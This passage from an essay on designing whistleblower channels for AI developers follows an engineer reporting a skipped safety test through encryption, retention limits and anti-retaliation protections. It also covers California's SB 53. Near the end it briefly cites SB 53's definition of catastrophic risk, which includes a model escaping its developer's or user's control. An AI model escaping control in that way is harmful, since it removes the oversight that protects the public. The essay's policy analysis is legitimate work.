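Handlers also need somewhere to discuss a case. GlobaLeaks lets them comment on the case and encrypts their comments along with the report, so they have less reason to use Slack. This is less convenient when they need help from a technical expert who has no account. Pasting text from the report into a chat would be quick but would create a copy outside the system. A handler could instead ask the expert for the results of every test promised for the release, without mentioning a report.

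Downloads are harder to avoid. GlobaLeaks doesn't protect files once a recipient downloads them, but it recommends opening attachments on a computer with no network connection because they may contain malware. Handlers who follow that advice have to carry the files on a USB stick. They should encrypt the stick and wipe it afterwards.

### Holding the name apart from the allegation

For reports on paper, the Garante gives the example of two sealed envelopes, one holding the reporter's name and the other the allegation, so the investigator can read the allegation without seeing the name. A digital channel can do the same by storing the name in a separate record under a case number. WhistleblowingIT's guide mentions an optional "identity custodian", who can hold the names and decide whether an investigator needs to see one.

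If the engineer's name is stored separately from the allegation, a thief who steals the investigator's laptop won't find the name on it. This separation is useless if one administrator holds the keys to both records, or if the investigator copies the name into the case notes. It also can't hide clues to the engineer's identity in the allegation itself.

The arrangement may frustrate investigators, who have to send every question through the custodian and can't easily judge how reliable the reporter is. That seems acceptable for the skipped test, where the evidence is in a folder. The arrangement would work less well for a complaint about how a manager treated one person, because the investigator couldn't look into it without knowing who that person was.

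### Deleting on schedule

If a company receives 40 reports a year and keeps each one for ten years, a thief who copies the database gets 400 reports. Keeping each one for only six months reduces that to 20.

Retention also changes the risk to each reporter. For illustration only, the last column of the table assumes a 2% chance each year that somebody steals the database.

| Reports kept for | Reports exposed in one theft | Chance that a given report is stolen |
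|---|---|---|
| 90 days, the GlobaLeaks default | 10 | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 20 | 1% |
| 12 months, the WhistleblowingIT default | 40 | 2% |
| 5 years, the Italian limit | 200 | 10% |
| 10 years | 400 | 18% |

The real totals would be somewhat higher. Italy's five years start when the employer tells the reporter the outcome, so the time spent investigating is added to them. WhistleblowingIT keeps backups for seven days, which would add less than one report to the total. More seriously, its handlers can extend a deadline as often as they like, so the default would have little effect if they extended every case. A company could require a second person to approve each extension.

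GlobaLeaks overwrites deleted files and database entries so a thief can't easily recover them from the disk. It can't delete copies in email, downloaded folders or the legal department's archive. A legal hold would also suspend scheduled deletions.

Deletion can also hurt the reporter. An engineer who loses their job may need to prove that the company received their safety report beforehand, and the deleted file may have been the best evidence. The system could give each reporter a dated, digitally signed acknowledgement to keep at home. Reporters should be able to decline it, because it could expose them if someone else found it.

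Deleting a report also has a downside for the company, because an investigator can't connect it with a later complaint. The Italian guidelines suggest a way around this by allowing an employer to keep disciplinary records longer than the report that led to them, since those records should not normally point to the reporter. For example, a note that a manager once marked an unfinished test as done would be enough for an investigator to see a pattern when a similar complaint arrives.

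### Keeping reports out of company-wide AI search

Search tools typically work from an index, which is a searchable copy of text from many systems. If a company's AI search tool indexes the case files, it creates another copy of every report, possibly with looser access rules than the original. The company should exclude the case system, the handlers' mailboxes and the investigators' folders from the index. Hiding the results from most users is weaker protection, because the text would still be in the index and a permissions mistake could expose it.

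To check that reports stay inside the channel, the company can file a made-up report containing an unusual phrase, then search for the phrase from an ordinary account and from an administrator's. If either search finds it, a copy of the report has left the channel. The test takes little enough effort to repeat after every change to the search tool.

Investigators could no longer use the company's main AI tool to look for related complaints. A separate model running inside the case system could do this instead, if the company thinks it is worth the expense.

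However, exclusion doesn't stop a manager who already has the report from using AI to search everyone's ordinary messages for its author. Enforcing a rule against such searches requires someone outside the manager's chain of command to review the search logs.

### Psst's encrypted deposits

The nonprofit Psst lets people in technology companies and government agencies wait until a colleague has raised the same concern. According to GIJN, they can deposit even small pieces of information in an encrypted digital safe, stay anonymous, and wait for a match with somebody else from the same organisation. They can also ask straight away for free legal advice or contact with a journalist. Psst repeatedly reminds them not to use a work device.

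Matching could make the employer's search for the author harder. In the earlier example, only 12 people could see both the empty folder and the release tracker. If one person reports the folder and another reports the tracker, the first could be any of the 40 people with access to the folder, and the second any of the 200 with access to the tracker. A manager who assumes a single author might search the wrong list. The two reporters also support each other's accounts, which makes them harder to dismiss as one disgruntled employee.

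There is little evidence so far on how well this works. Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in a test version of the safe. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson said the system had found at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away instead of waiting.

Waiting may not suit the engineer, because the employer is about to release the model. If each of the eleven other team members has a 2% chance of making a deposit about the skipped test, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. That chance would be higher if Psst advertised at the company, but a match might still come after the release.

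GIJN's article does not say who holds the keys to the safe. Gibson said that Psst loosely modelled the safe on Callisto Vault, a tool for college students reporting sexual assault, which compares a unique identifier to find students who have named the same perpetrator. Software can compare identifiers without reading the rest of a report. But two engineers may describe the same skipped test in different words, so a person or a program may have to read both descriptions to see that they match. If Psst can read unmatched deposits, a thief or a court might be able to get them too.

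A hostile manager could also make a false deposit about the skipped test and wait to see whether it matched another one. Even a notice with no details beyond the match would confirm that somebody on the team had talked. This trick would be harder if lawyers questioned both depositors before telling either of them anything.

### One report through three designs

If the engineer reports the skipped test by ordinary email from a work account, copies stay in the engineer's sent folder, on the mail server, in the compliance officer's inbox and perhaps on the officer's phone. The logs record the sender and the time. Using a new personal account would remove the engineer's name, but the logs would still show when the message arrived.

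With a standard hotline vendor, the engineer reports anonymously through the web form. The vendor's own systems can read the stored report, and the compliance officer downloads it and discusses it with a colleague.

The third design follows the new SecureDrop protocol. The engineer's personal computer encrypts the report, then sends it over Tor. The server stores the encrypted report but can't decrypt it, because the key is on the officer's device.

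| Who is looking | Ordinary email | Standard hotline vendor | End-to-end encrypted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of the database | The engineer's name, the report and all replies | The report and all replies, perhaps with network addresses, and names where reporters gave them | Unreadable text, and perhaps its size and time of arrival |
| Thief of a recipient's laptop | Every report in the mailbox | Downloaded reports, and open cases if the laptop is logged in | Reports to that recipient, if the key is on the laptop and unlocked |
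| Hostile executive | Everything, by ordering IT to open the mailbox | The report, by pressing a handler for it, and perhaps the company's logs of visits | Whatever a recipient passes on |

GlobaLeaks offers a level of protection between the vendor's and the end-to-end design's. It protects reports well if the database is stolen, but an intruder on the running server could read them, and so could an administrator if escrow is on.

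Journalists who use SecureDrop keep the key that decrypts submissions on a separate computer that never connects to a network. Someone who steals or takes over a journalist's everyday laptop may be able to download reports but can't decrypt them. This is safer but tedious, and a compliance officer with 40 reports a year may be more willing to put up with it than one with 4,000.

Encryption helps least against a hostile executive. GlobaLeaks is designed on the assumption that recipients can be trusted, and SecureDrop on the assumption that the organisation hosting it wants to keep its sources anonymous and will resist demands to identify them. A newspaper has good reasons to protect its sources, but an employer may not if a report threatens a release.

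Somebody also has to act on the report, and doing so reveals to the manager that a report exists. If the officer asks about the empty folder the next morning, the manager can start looking for the source among the 12 people who knew about it, whichever design the engineer used. If a recipient hands over the report, the manager could then compare it with those people's writing. The choice of recipients therefore matters at least as much as the choice of software, and at least one recipient should be someone the executive can't fire.

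### Reading stolen reports years later

A thief who can't read an encrypted report today can keep it until the encryption fails. On 2 December 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies did not consider the discoveries "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026).

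Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

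GlobaLeaks protects its report keys with Curve25519, and SecureDrop's threat model relies on 4,096-bit RSA. Neither method is post-quantum, but the public statements give no basis for saying that the new discoveries affect either. The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several common methods, but, as Matishak and Martin point out, it did not say that anyone had broken them. It also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

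If a method like Curve25519 were broken, a thief with an old copy of a GlobaLeaks database could work out a recipient's private key from the public one, without the password. That key would open every report in the copy addressed to that recipient. The company couldn't prevent this by changing passwords or upgrading its server, because the thief would already have the copy.

How much this matters depends on who stole the data. A criminal who wants a quick ransom may throw away unreadable files, whereas a foreign intelligence service might well keep them for decades. By then the engineer may have left the company and sold their shares, and the manager may have forgotten the release. But people in AI often move between a small number of employers, so exposing someone who once reported a powerful executive could still harm them.

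Deleting reports early helps here too, since a thief can keep only what was in the database on the day of the theft. For new reports, the SecureDrop protocol described by Berra and colleagues combines established and post-quantum encryption, with the aim that a thief must break both to read anything. This seems wise, because the newer methods could have weaknesses of their own. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

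Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner. Those plans may not cover a hotline vendor's database. Employees at both companies could ask whether the vendor has the same deadline, and whether it will re-encrypt old reports or delete them.

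## Choosing the protections that reduce retaliation

Even a well-designed channel may not keep the engineer's name secret forever, and a manager can retaliate on suspicion alone. A company therefore needs other protections, and it should know whether each one prevents retaliation, compensates the whistleblower afterwards, or encourages more people to report.

These effects are easy to confuse. Suppose 40 people report in a year and 10 of them suffer retaliation. The company adds a protection, and the next year 80 people report and 16 suffer retaliation. The number of victims has risen, but each reporter's risk has fallen from 25% to 20%. Few studies of retaliation can measure that risk, because researchers seldom know how many people reported.

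### How often reporters suffer retaliation

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic sources.

They found retaliation in 57–67% of the cases. The figure is a range because the sources didn't always show whether retaliation had occurred. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers unjustly lost their jobs. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped the careers of 17–30%.

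The retaliation figure is probably too high for ordinary employees who report a problem, because the lists leave out people whose managers thanked them and fixed it. But the lists also miss people whose employers silenced them before anyone noticed, which biases the figure downward. With only 30 cases, chance alone could move the figure by almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

The hotline vendor NAVEX, which Anthropic uses, has far more data but a commercial interest in how people read it. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. About 1.2% of the reports, or roughly 28,000, alleged retaliation. The organisations upheld 16% of the retaliation complaints they decided, whereas the median organisation upheld 44% of all complaints.

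That gap has at least two possible explanations. Retaliation may be harder to prove than, say, a safety hazard because it depends on a manager's motive, or companies may be reluctant to find that they punished someone for using their own hotline. The data can't separate the two because the accused employer also decides the case.

Surveys can reach people who never complained, but the results seem to depend heavily on who is asked and how. Keating's *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* cites two examples. In a 2024 report by the ethics company Ethisphere, based on 2 million responses, 93% of employees said they were inclined to report misconduct, but only 50% did so. In a 2023 survey by the organisation ECI, 72% of employees who saw misconduct reported it.

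Keating, an employment lawyer, blames the silence on fear of retaliation, but people also stay quiet because they expect nothing to happen. Beri and Baker found this doubt in at least 40% of their cases and fear of retaliation in at least 43%. Even a company that protects reporters perfectly may hear very little if it ignores their reports.

#### Busy hotlines and lawsuits

Companies whose staff use internal channels more seem to have less legal trouble. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a high number of reports is a sign that management is dealing with problems early. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the use of an internal system was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following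 year and 9.1% lower settlements.

This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply get more reports and fewer lawsuits. The finding also isn't independent of the benchmark, since NAVEX supplied the hotline data, as Welch explains in an article for the company. The study didn't measure what happened to the reporters, but it does give executives a selfish reason to protect them.

### Anonymity

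Anonymity could prevent retaliation from starting, but there is little direct evidence on how often it does. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them lost it. All four had gone to the press or to WikiLeaks, so their experience is weak evidence about company hotlines.

The engineer's small anonymity set is not unusual. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) looked at case studies from Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. In most of them the anonymity set was small, and sometimes it was one person.

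The best experiment measured reporting, not retaliation. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by their supervisors. According to VoxDev, the researchers randomly assigned 2,245 workers to different survey methods. Some answered directly. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a worker whose complaint leaked could say the computer had generated it.

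*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues), a later version of the paper, found that reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. Reports of threatening behaviour, which workers were already more willing to mention, rose by 45% from 9.9%.

The company can still use the scrambled answers. Suppose 6% of workers truly complain and the survey turns 20% of the other answers into complaints. The survey then records complaints from 24.8% of workers (6% plus a fifth of 94%). If a supervisor sees one of these complaints, there is only a 24% chance that the worker really made it. But the company knows the 20% rate, so it can calculate the true share of workers who complained: (24.8 − 20) / 80 = 6%.

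Leaving workers' teams out of the data, a conventional way to protect anonymity, did not significantly increase reporting, and it stopped the researchers from calculating results for each team. Workers apparently cared more about being able to deny a complaint than about whether the data identified their team.

An AI developer couldn't protect the engineer's written report by scrambling it, because a detail like the empty results folder would show that a computer hadn't generated the report at random. But the developer could ask all its technical staff every few months whether they know of a promised safety test that didn't run, and scramble the answers. The results would be too noisy to be useful for a team of twelve, but in a department of several hundred they could show the board that a problem existed somewhere.

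#### Hiding which report led to an investigation

An investigation can expose a reporter even if the reporting channel stays secure. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an auditor who receives reports in confidence and then chooses which company or team to inspect. If the auditor only inspects those who have been reported, the people inspected learn that somebody reported them. The auditor can give reporters some cover by making the choice partly random.

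Richter and Kusner set a limit, δ, on how much one report may change the probability of any set of audit decisions. If δ is 0.1, a manager who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular report was filed will guess correctly at most 55% of the time after watching all the audits.

The obvious method is to pick a target at random some of the time, and otherwise to pick the one with the most reports. The researchers prove that this barely works. With ten targets, a random choice misses the most-reported target 90% of the time, and at the same δ the obvious method still misses it at least 80% of the time. Their method adds random noise to a running count of reports about each target, then picks the highest noisy count. It did much better in simulations, as long as one target had clearly more reports than the rest.

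The engineer has only one report to make. With δ at 0.1, it can raise the chance of an inspection on any given occasion by at most ten percentage points, which is hardly enough when a release is days away. A company could hide whether anyone reported more simply, by checking the results of every promised test before every release. The manager then couldn't infer from an inspector opening the folder that someone had made a report.

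### The case against anonymity

Keating argues that anonymous complaints are much harder to investigate, and that companies should aim for a culture in which people give their names. The NAVEX benchmark supports the first claim. Only 31% of anonymous reporters at the median organisation returned to the system after filing, so the investigator's questions often went unread. Organisations upheld a median of 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. The true gap may be wider, because NAVEX leaves out cases that closed for lack of information, and many of those were probably anonymous.

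However, some of the gap comes from what people report. Only 7% of reports about imminent threats were anonymous, and organisations upheld 83% of the threat reports they decided. For discrimination, 40% were anonymous and organisations upheld 32%. People seem to hide their names more often when the allegation is hard to prove anyway. Web reports were more likely to be anonymous than phone reports (71% against 50%), yet organisations upheld more of the web reports.

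The comparison also assumes that anonymous reporters would otherwise have given their names. At the median organisation, 55% of reports are anonymous. At the two rates above, 100 reports would include about 19 confirmed problems from anonymous reporters and 22 or 23 from named ones. If the company abolished anonymity, about two-thirds of the anonymous reporters would have to come forward by name to keep those 19, even if investigators upheld half of their reports. This is rough arithmetic with medians, but it suggests that abolishing anonymity would probably reduce the number of confirmed problems wherever fear is common.

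The risk of false accusations is a serious objection to anonymous reporting, because an innocent manager can't easily answer an accuser who never appears. The benchmark doesn't show how common malicious reports are, because an unsubstantiated report may be a lie, an honest mistake, or a true allegation that nobody could prove. A sensible safeguard is to require evidence beyond the anonymous report before disciplining anyone. The engineer's report would easily meet that requirement, since the folder itself is the evidence.

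### Rules against identifying the reporter

A company can forbid its staff to search for the author of a report. Barclays had a policy of protecting anonymous whistleblowers in 2016, but it did not stop the chief executive, Jes Staley, from trying to find out who had written a letter about him and a colleague. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank regulator, fined him and explained why in its *Final Notice* (2018).

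On 21 June 2016 a board member received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone claiming to be a shareholder. It criticised the hiring of a senior employee and Staley's handling of concerns about that person at a previous employer. Three days later a similar letter reached the bank's New York office, apparently from a group of employees.

Staley thought the letters came from outside the bank and were a malicious attack on his colleague. On 28 June he asked the security department to identify the author of the first letter. The next day, senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, told him not to pursue this. He accepted their advice, and security dropped the matter before taking any specific steps.

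On 8 July the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. On 11 July, without telling compliance, he told security that he had clearance to resume the search.

A Barclays employee in the United States then took the envelope to outside contacts, who supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. Security tried and failed to get video of the purchase, and never identified the author.

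The board learned of the search in early 2017. In May 2018 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA fined Staley a total of £642,430, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, according to Personnel Today. The fines and the bonus cut together came to about a quarter of the £4.6 million that the PRA counted as his annual pay. The FCA said the fine would have been £917,800 if he hadn't settled early. The regulators also required Barclays to tell them every year about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and the Bank of England said the requirements would run until the end of 2020.

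The policy worked the first time because Staley's colleagues were willing to say no to him. It failed the second time, and the author probably avoided being identified only because the video was unavailable. The fine came almost two years later. It may have made other executives more careful, but we can't tell from one case, and searches that identify a whistleblower are less likely to become public.

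The bank's policy also covered only employees, but nobody can tell whether an anonymous letter comes from an employee without finding out who wrote it. The bank's whistleblowing team sensibly investigated all anonymous letters the same way. The FCA noted that since September 2016 British rules have required banks to protect reports made by "any person".

The other gap was in enforcing the exception for malicious reports. Under the policy, the whistleblowing team had to find that an allegation was false and malicious before anyone could look for its author. Staley made that judgement himself, although he was a subject of the complaint. Requiring security to get written clearance from compliance would have exposed his misunderstanding before the search resumed.

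#### Who may search at an AI developer

Staley's search took weeks and needed outside help. A manager at an AI developer might get a list of suspects in an afternoon by giving the report to an internal search tool. The rule should therefore bind the people who run the logs and search tools, as well as managers:

- Nobody may search for the author of a report, including one that arrives by letter or from outside the company.
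- The only exceptions are ones the company has listed in advance, such as a credible threat of violence.
- Two people outside the accused manager's chain of command must approve an exception in writing, and at least one of them should be a director who isn't an executive.
- The search tool logs every request, including those that the approvers refuse, and the log goes to the board's audit committee.

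Leak investigations need their own limits, because a company could use one to look for an internal whistleblower while claiming to look for someone who talked to the press. Investigators should have no access to hotline files. If they come across an internal report by accident, they should not tell the whistleblower's managers.

Governments are beginning to write such bans into law. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes one in Japan that was scheduled to take effect on 1 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether it works.

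### Recipients independent of management

The Barclays compliance staff resisted a chief executive who was ultimately their boss. Others might not, so it seems safer for at least one recipient to be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a non-executive director or an outside ombudsman.

The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the studies above compares retaliation at companies with and without independent recipients. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. They may have lost faith in internal recipients. But people who go to the press are also more likely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, which would exaggerate the shift.

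A reporting channel that is independent only in name can also leave a reporter worse off. In Canada, public servants need an integrity commissioner's permission to take a retaliation case to a special tribunal. *Are whistleblowing laws working?* (Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, 2021), a review by the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, found that the commissioner had consistently refused permission. The tribunal had made only two decisions since the law passed in 2005, both against the whistleblowers. An independent recipient of reports at an AI developer would need the power to open an investigation, and a way to reach the board if management blocks it.

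### Monitoring reporters' careers

Some retaliation happens too slowly for anyone to notice at the time. An engineer who reported a concern might get a slightly worse performance rating in the spring, then be passed over for promotion in the autumn. OpenAI's policy allows for a check on some people who report concerns 30 to 45 days after a case closes, which could easily miss both.

A longer check would compare each reporter's pay, ratings, project access and departure with those of similar colleagues for perhaps two years. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos showed in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that this kind of tracking is possible on a large scale. They used lawsuits, a professional networking site and background checks to study what happened to as many as 1,168 people who had reported fraud against the US government.

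A single company would have much less data. Suppose 40 named people report in a year, and 15% of all staff normally leave within the following year. Six departures among the reporters would be ordinary. Nine or more would happen by chance about 14% of the time, but twelve or more only about 1%. Monitoring could therefore reveal that a company routinely drives out reporters, but it couldn't prove that any one of them left because of a report. A sudden fall in someone's rating would still be a good reason to ask the manager for an explanation.

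None of the studies above tests whether monitoring deters managers from retaliating, and monitoring can't protect anonymous reporters. It also requires the company to keep a list of reporters for years, which a thief could steal. The person who does the monitoring should hold that list outside the HR system and request data on whole departments, so that no log reveals which employee is being monitored.

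### A reversed burden of proof

The burden of proof determines whether the engineer must prove that the report caused a harmful act or the company must prove that it did not. Suppose the company dismisses the engineer three weeks after the report and blames poor performance. If the engineer has to prove the real reason, they will need evidence that is mostly in the company's files.

Feinstein and colleagues describe two rules that are more favorable to whistleblowers. Under the American rule, the engineer only has to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. Under the European Union's rule, the employer must show that the dismissal had no link to the report.

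They searched for court outcomes in 37 countries and found no reported decisions in 22 of them. Whistleblowers won 80 of 379 decisions on the merits, or 21%. In the United States, success rates rose from 1–5% a year to 10–30% after the government changed the burden of proof. Feinstein and colleagues accept that other factors may have contributed, but the increase is large and is what the change should produce.

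In a single year, British whistleblowers won 31 of 184 decisions on the merits (17%), while US federal employees won 7 of 65 (11%), although according to the review, of the two laws, only the American one reverses the burden of proof. These rates don't show that the rule backfires, because the two countries' courts hear different cases and a strong rule may lead employers to settle claims they would lose. At the US agency that handles many private-sector complaints, fewer than 3% of formal determinations in 2018 found illegal retaliation, but 19.6% of whistleblowers obtained some relief when settlements are included.

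Reversing the burden of proof therefore mainly helps reporters get compensation. It may also prevent some retaliation if managers know they will have to justify a dismissal, though some may just document their reasons more carefully. It does less for anonymous reporters, because the employer can say it never knew who they were.

### Comparing Europe with North America

According to NAVEX (2025), its clients headquartered in Europe upheld 32% of retaliation complaints in 2024, and those headquartered in North America upheld 17%. These figures don't show that European companies retaliate more, or that reporters are safer in Europe because companies there take complaints seriously.

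The burden of proof alone could explain the whole difference. Suppose managers behave identically in both regions, and each region has the same 100 complaints. In 17 of them, emails prove that the manager retaliated. In 68, records prove that the manager had an innocent reason. The other 15 are unclear. An investigator who requires proof of retaliation upholds 17 complaints, while one who requires the employer to prove its innocence also upholds the 15 unclear ones, for a total of 32.

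This explanation assumes that company investigators apply roughly the same standard as a court. NAVEX doesn't mention the burden of proof, so it remains a guess. In its favour, clients in every region upheld between 45% and 48% of complaints overall, so the Europeans weren't simply more willing to believe any complaint. But American law often shifts the burden too, so the legal contrast is weaker than in the example.

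Other explanations fit too. North American companies received more than twice as many reports for their size, so Europeans may complain only in blatant cases, which their employers would uphold more often. European companies also took a median of 69 days to close a case, compared with 19 in North America, and may have found more evidence in that time. Because NAVEX sorts companies by headquarters, someone working in Texas for a German company counts as European.

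Even if every investigation reached the right answer, the upheld rate would not measure the risk of retaliation. It is a share of complaints, whereas the risk is a share of reporters. Suppose 1,000 people report problems at each of two companies:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters who suffer retaliation | 100 | 20 |
| Complaints of retaliation | 10 | 40 |
| Complaints upheld | 3 | 7 |
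| Upheld rate | 30% | 18% |
| Actual risk to a reporter | 10% | 2% |

Most victims at the first company are too frightened to complain, while every victim at the second complains, as do 20 people who have mistaken an ordinary decision for retaliation. With other numbers, the company with a higher share of complaints upheld could be the safer one.

Researchers could test the burden-of-proof explanation by giving the same case files to investigators in both regions. To compare the risk of retaliation, they would have to follow whistleblowers, including those who never file a complaint.

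### Interim reinstatement

A dismissed reporter may run out of money before a court decides the case. In Britain, one in five whistleblowers whose cases were decided in 2018 had waited more than three years, according to a parliamentary group that Feinstein and colleagues cite. Interim reinstatement puts the reporter back in the job while the case continues. It also removes the employer's incentive to delay, since the employer has to pay the reporter's salary for each extra month.

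Courts differ greatly in how readily they grant such interim relief. In Serbia they granted it in 10 of 11 cases, according to Pištaljka, an organisation whose lawyers represent whistleblowers there. In the British cases from 2018, only four of 224 whistleblowers asked for it and one got it. These numbers show that courts can act early if the law encourages them to, but not whether employers then retaliated less or how the whistleblowers fared once back at work.

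Reinstatement could be worth more to an AI company's staff than the final award. The Serbian whistleblowers who received damages got about $1,000 to $2,000, whereas an engineer who stays employed may keep earning rights to shares. But an employer can comply by paying the engineer to stay home without system access. That protects the engineer's income but removes the person best able to notice the next skipped test.

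A company can act without waiting for a court. It could promise that if it dismisses someone within, say, a year of a report, it will continue their pay and equity until an independent arbitrator has ruled. Keeping that promise would be expensive, so a manager might hesitate to dismiss someone who has made a report.

### Financial awards

Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied the effect of appeals court decisions that increased this financial incentive. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government spent longer investigating them and joined a larger percentage of them. That percentage should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims.

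This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the courts, not the whistleblowers, changed the incentive. It shows that awards encourage reporting, but they don't stop an employer from retaliating, and they compensate only whistleblowers whose cases succeed.

Reducing the financial harm of losing a job also seems to help. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits. After the increases, workers made more safety complaints to the regulator, and violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, which supports the idea that fear of losing income keeps people quiet.

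Unemployment benefits would mean little to someone with millions of dollars in company stock. Beri and Baker recommend that awards for AI whistleblowers exceed the 10–30% of penalties that US financial regulators pay, unless the penalties are very large. At 30%, the government would have to collect about $33 million in penalties for an award to replace the $10 million that a typical Anthropic employee may have held when the company went public. There may also be no penalty to share if the employer broke a public promise but no law.

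### Ranking the protections by evidence

The table puts the protections in order, starting with the one that has the strongest evidence of any useful effect.

| Protection | Main effect | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial awards | Encourages reporting | Dey and colleagues: more lawsuits, and a larger share that the government joined | Needs a penalty to share |
| Anonymity and deniability | Encourages reporting, and may prevent retaliation | Boudreau and colleagues: a randomised experiment with large effects | Tested scrambled survey answers, not hotline reports |
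| Reversed burden of proof | Compensates | Feinstein and colleagues: higher US success rates after the change | Other causes possible |
| Interim reinstatement | Compensates early | Feinstein and colleagues: granted in 10 of 11 Serbian cases | Shows only that courts grant it |
| Ban on identifying reporters | May prevent retaliation | Barclays: stopped one search and failed to stop another | A single case |
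| Independent recipients | May prevent retaliation | Beri and Baker: whistleblowers turned to outsiders over time | No comparison with other recipients |
| Career monitoring | May detect retaliation | Dey and colleagues: large-scale tracking is feasible | No test of its effect on managers |

Financial awards come first because the study of them followed real whistleblowers. The Bangladeshi experiment had a stronger design, but the method it tested is quite different from an anonymous hotline, and removing team names made no significant difference. None of these studies shows that a protection lowers a reporter's chance of suffering retaliation.

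The studies also don't test any of the seven at an AI developer. Anthropic's reports may be among the 2.37 million in the NAVEX benchmark, but NAVEX anonymises its data, so outsiders can't identify them. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, and it was more theoretical than theirs.

An AI developer should consider which protections it can provide and what they would cost, as well as where they rank in the table. It can't create a government award, but it can ban attempts to identify people who report concerns, and it can do so this week at almost no cost. The Barclays case suggests that the ban would stop at least some of these attempts. Continuing pay and equity after a dismissal would cost more, but would address the loss that staff probably fear most. A developer could also start filling the gap in the evidence by asking all its staff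 every year, with scrambled answers, whether they have reported a concern and whether they suffered for it.

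## Meeting the legal duties and knowing their limits

Most whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish someone for a report, but don't require them to ban searches for whoever made it, though such a ban may be inexpensive. The laws also largely leave employers to decide how to store reports. The engineer's legal position therefore depends on where they work, whether the company's shares trade publicly, and whether its promise to run the cyberattack test is in a legally binding document.

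### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, found in January 2026 that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer. Others may qualify too, since companies don't always publish how much computing they use.

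California's whistleblower rules, in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, 2025), require a large developer to give "covered employees" a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. The developer must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

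To send the monthly updates, a large developer needs a way to write to a person it can't name, such as the mailbox in GlobaLeaks. The quarterly sharing is riskier for reporters because it applies to the disclosures themselves, not to summaries. An executive who pushed for the early release could read the engineer's report if it accused only the team's manager. A careful company would remove identifying details first, but section 1107.1 doesn't require this.

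#### Whether the skipped test qualifies

The engineer could argue that the skipped test points to a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. To qualify as catastrophic, the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

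That list is a problem for the engineer. LawAI points out that a cyberattack doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out, however large the attack. If the company was mainly testing whether criminals could use the model, the danger falls outside the definition.

The better argument is that the company broke SB 53 itself. The law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how it manages them. If the promise to test is in the framework, skipping the test is probably a violation. If the promise was only in a blog post, the engineer would have to show that a public statement about the testing was false. The engineer should therefore cite the clause the company broke rather than estimate how many people an attack might hurt. The company could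 still reply that a test for human-directed attacks is unrelated to catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

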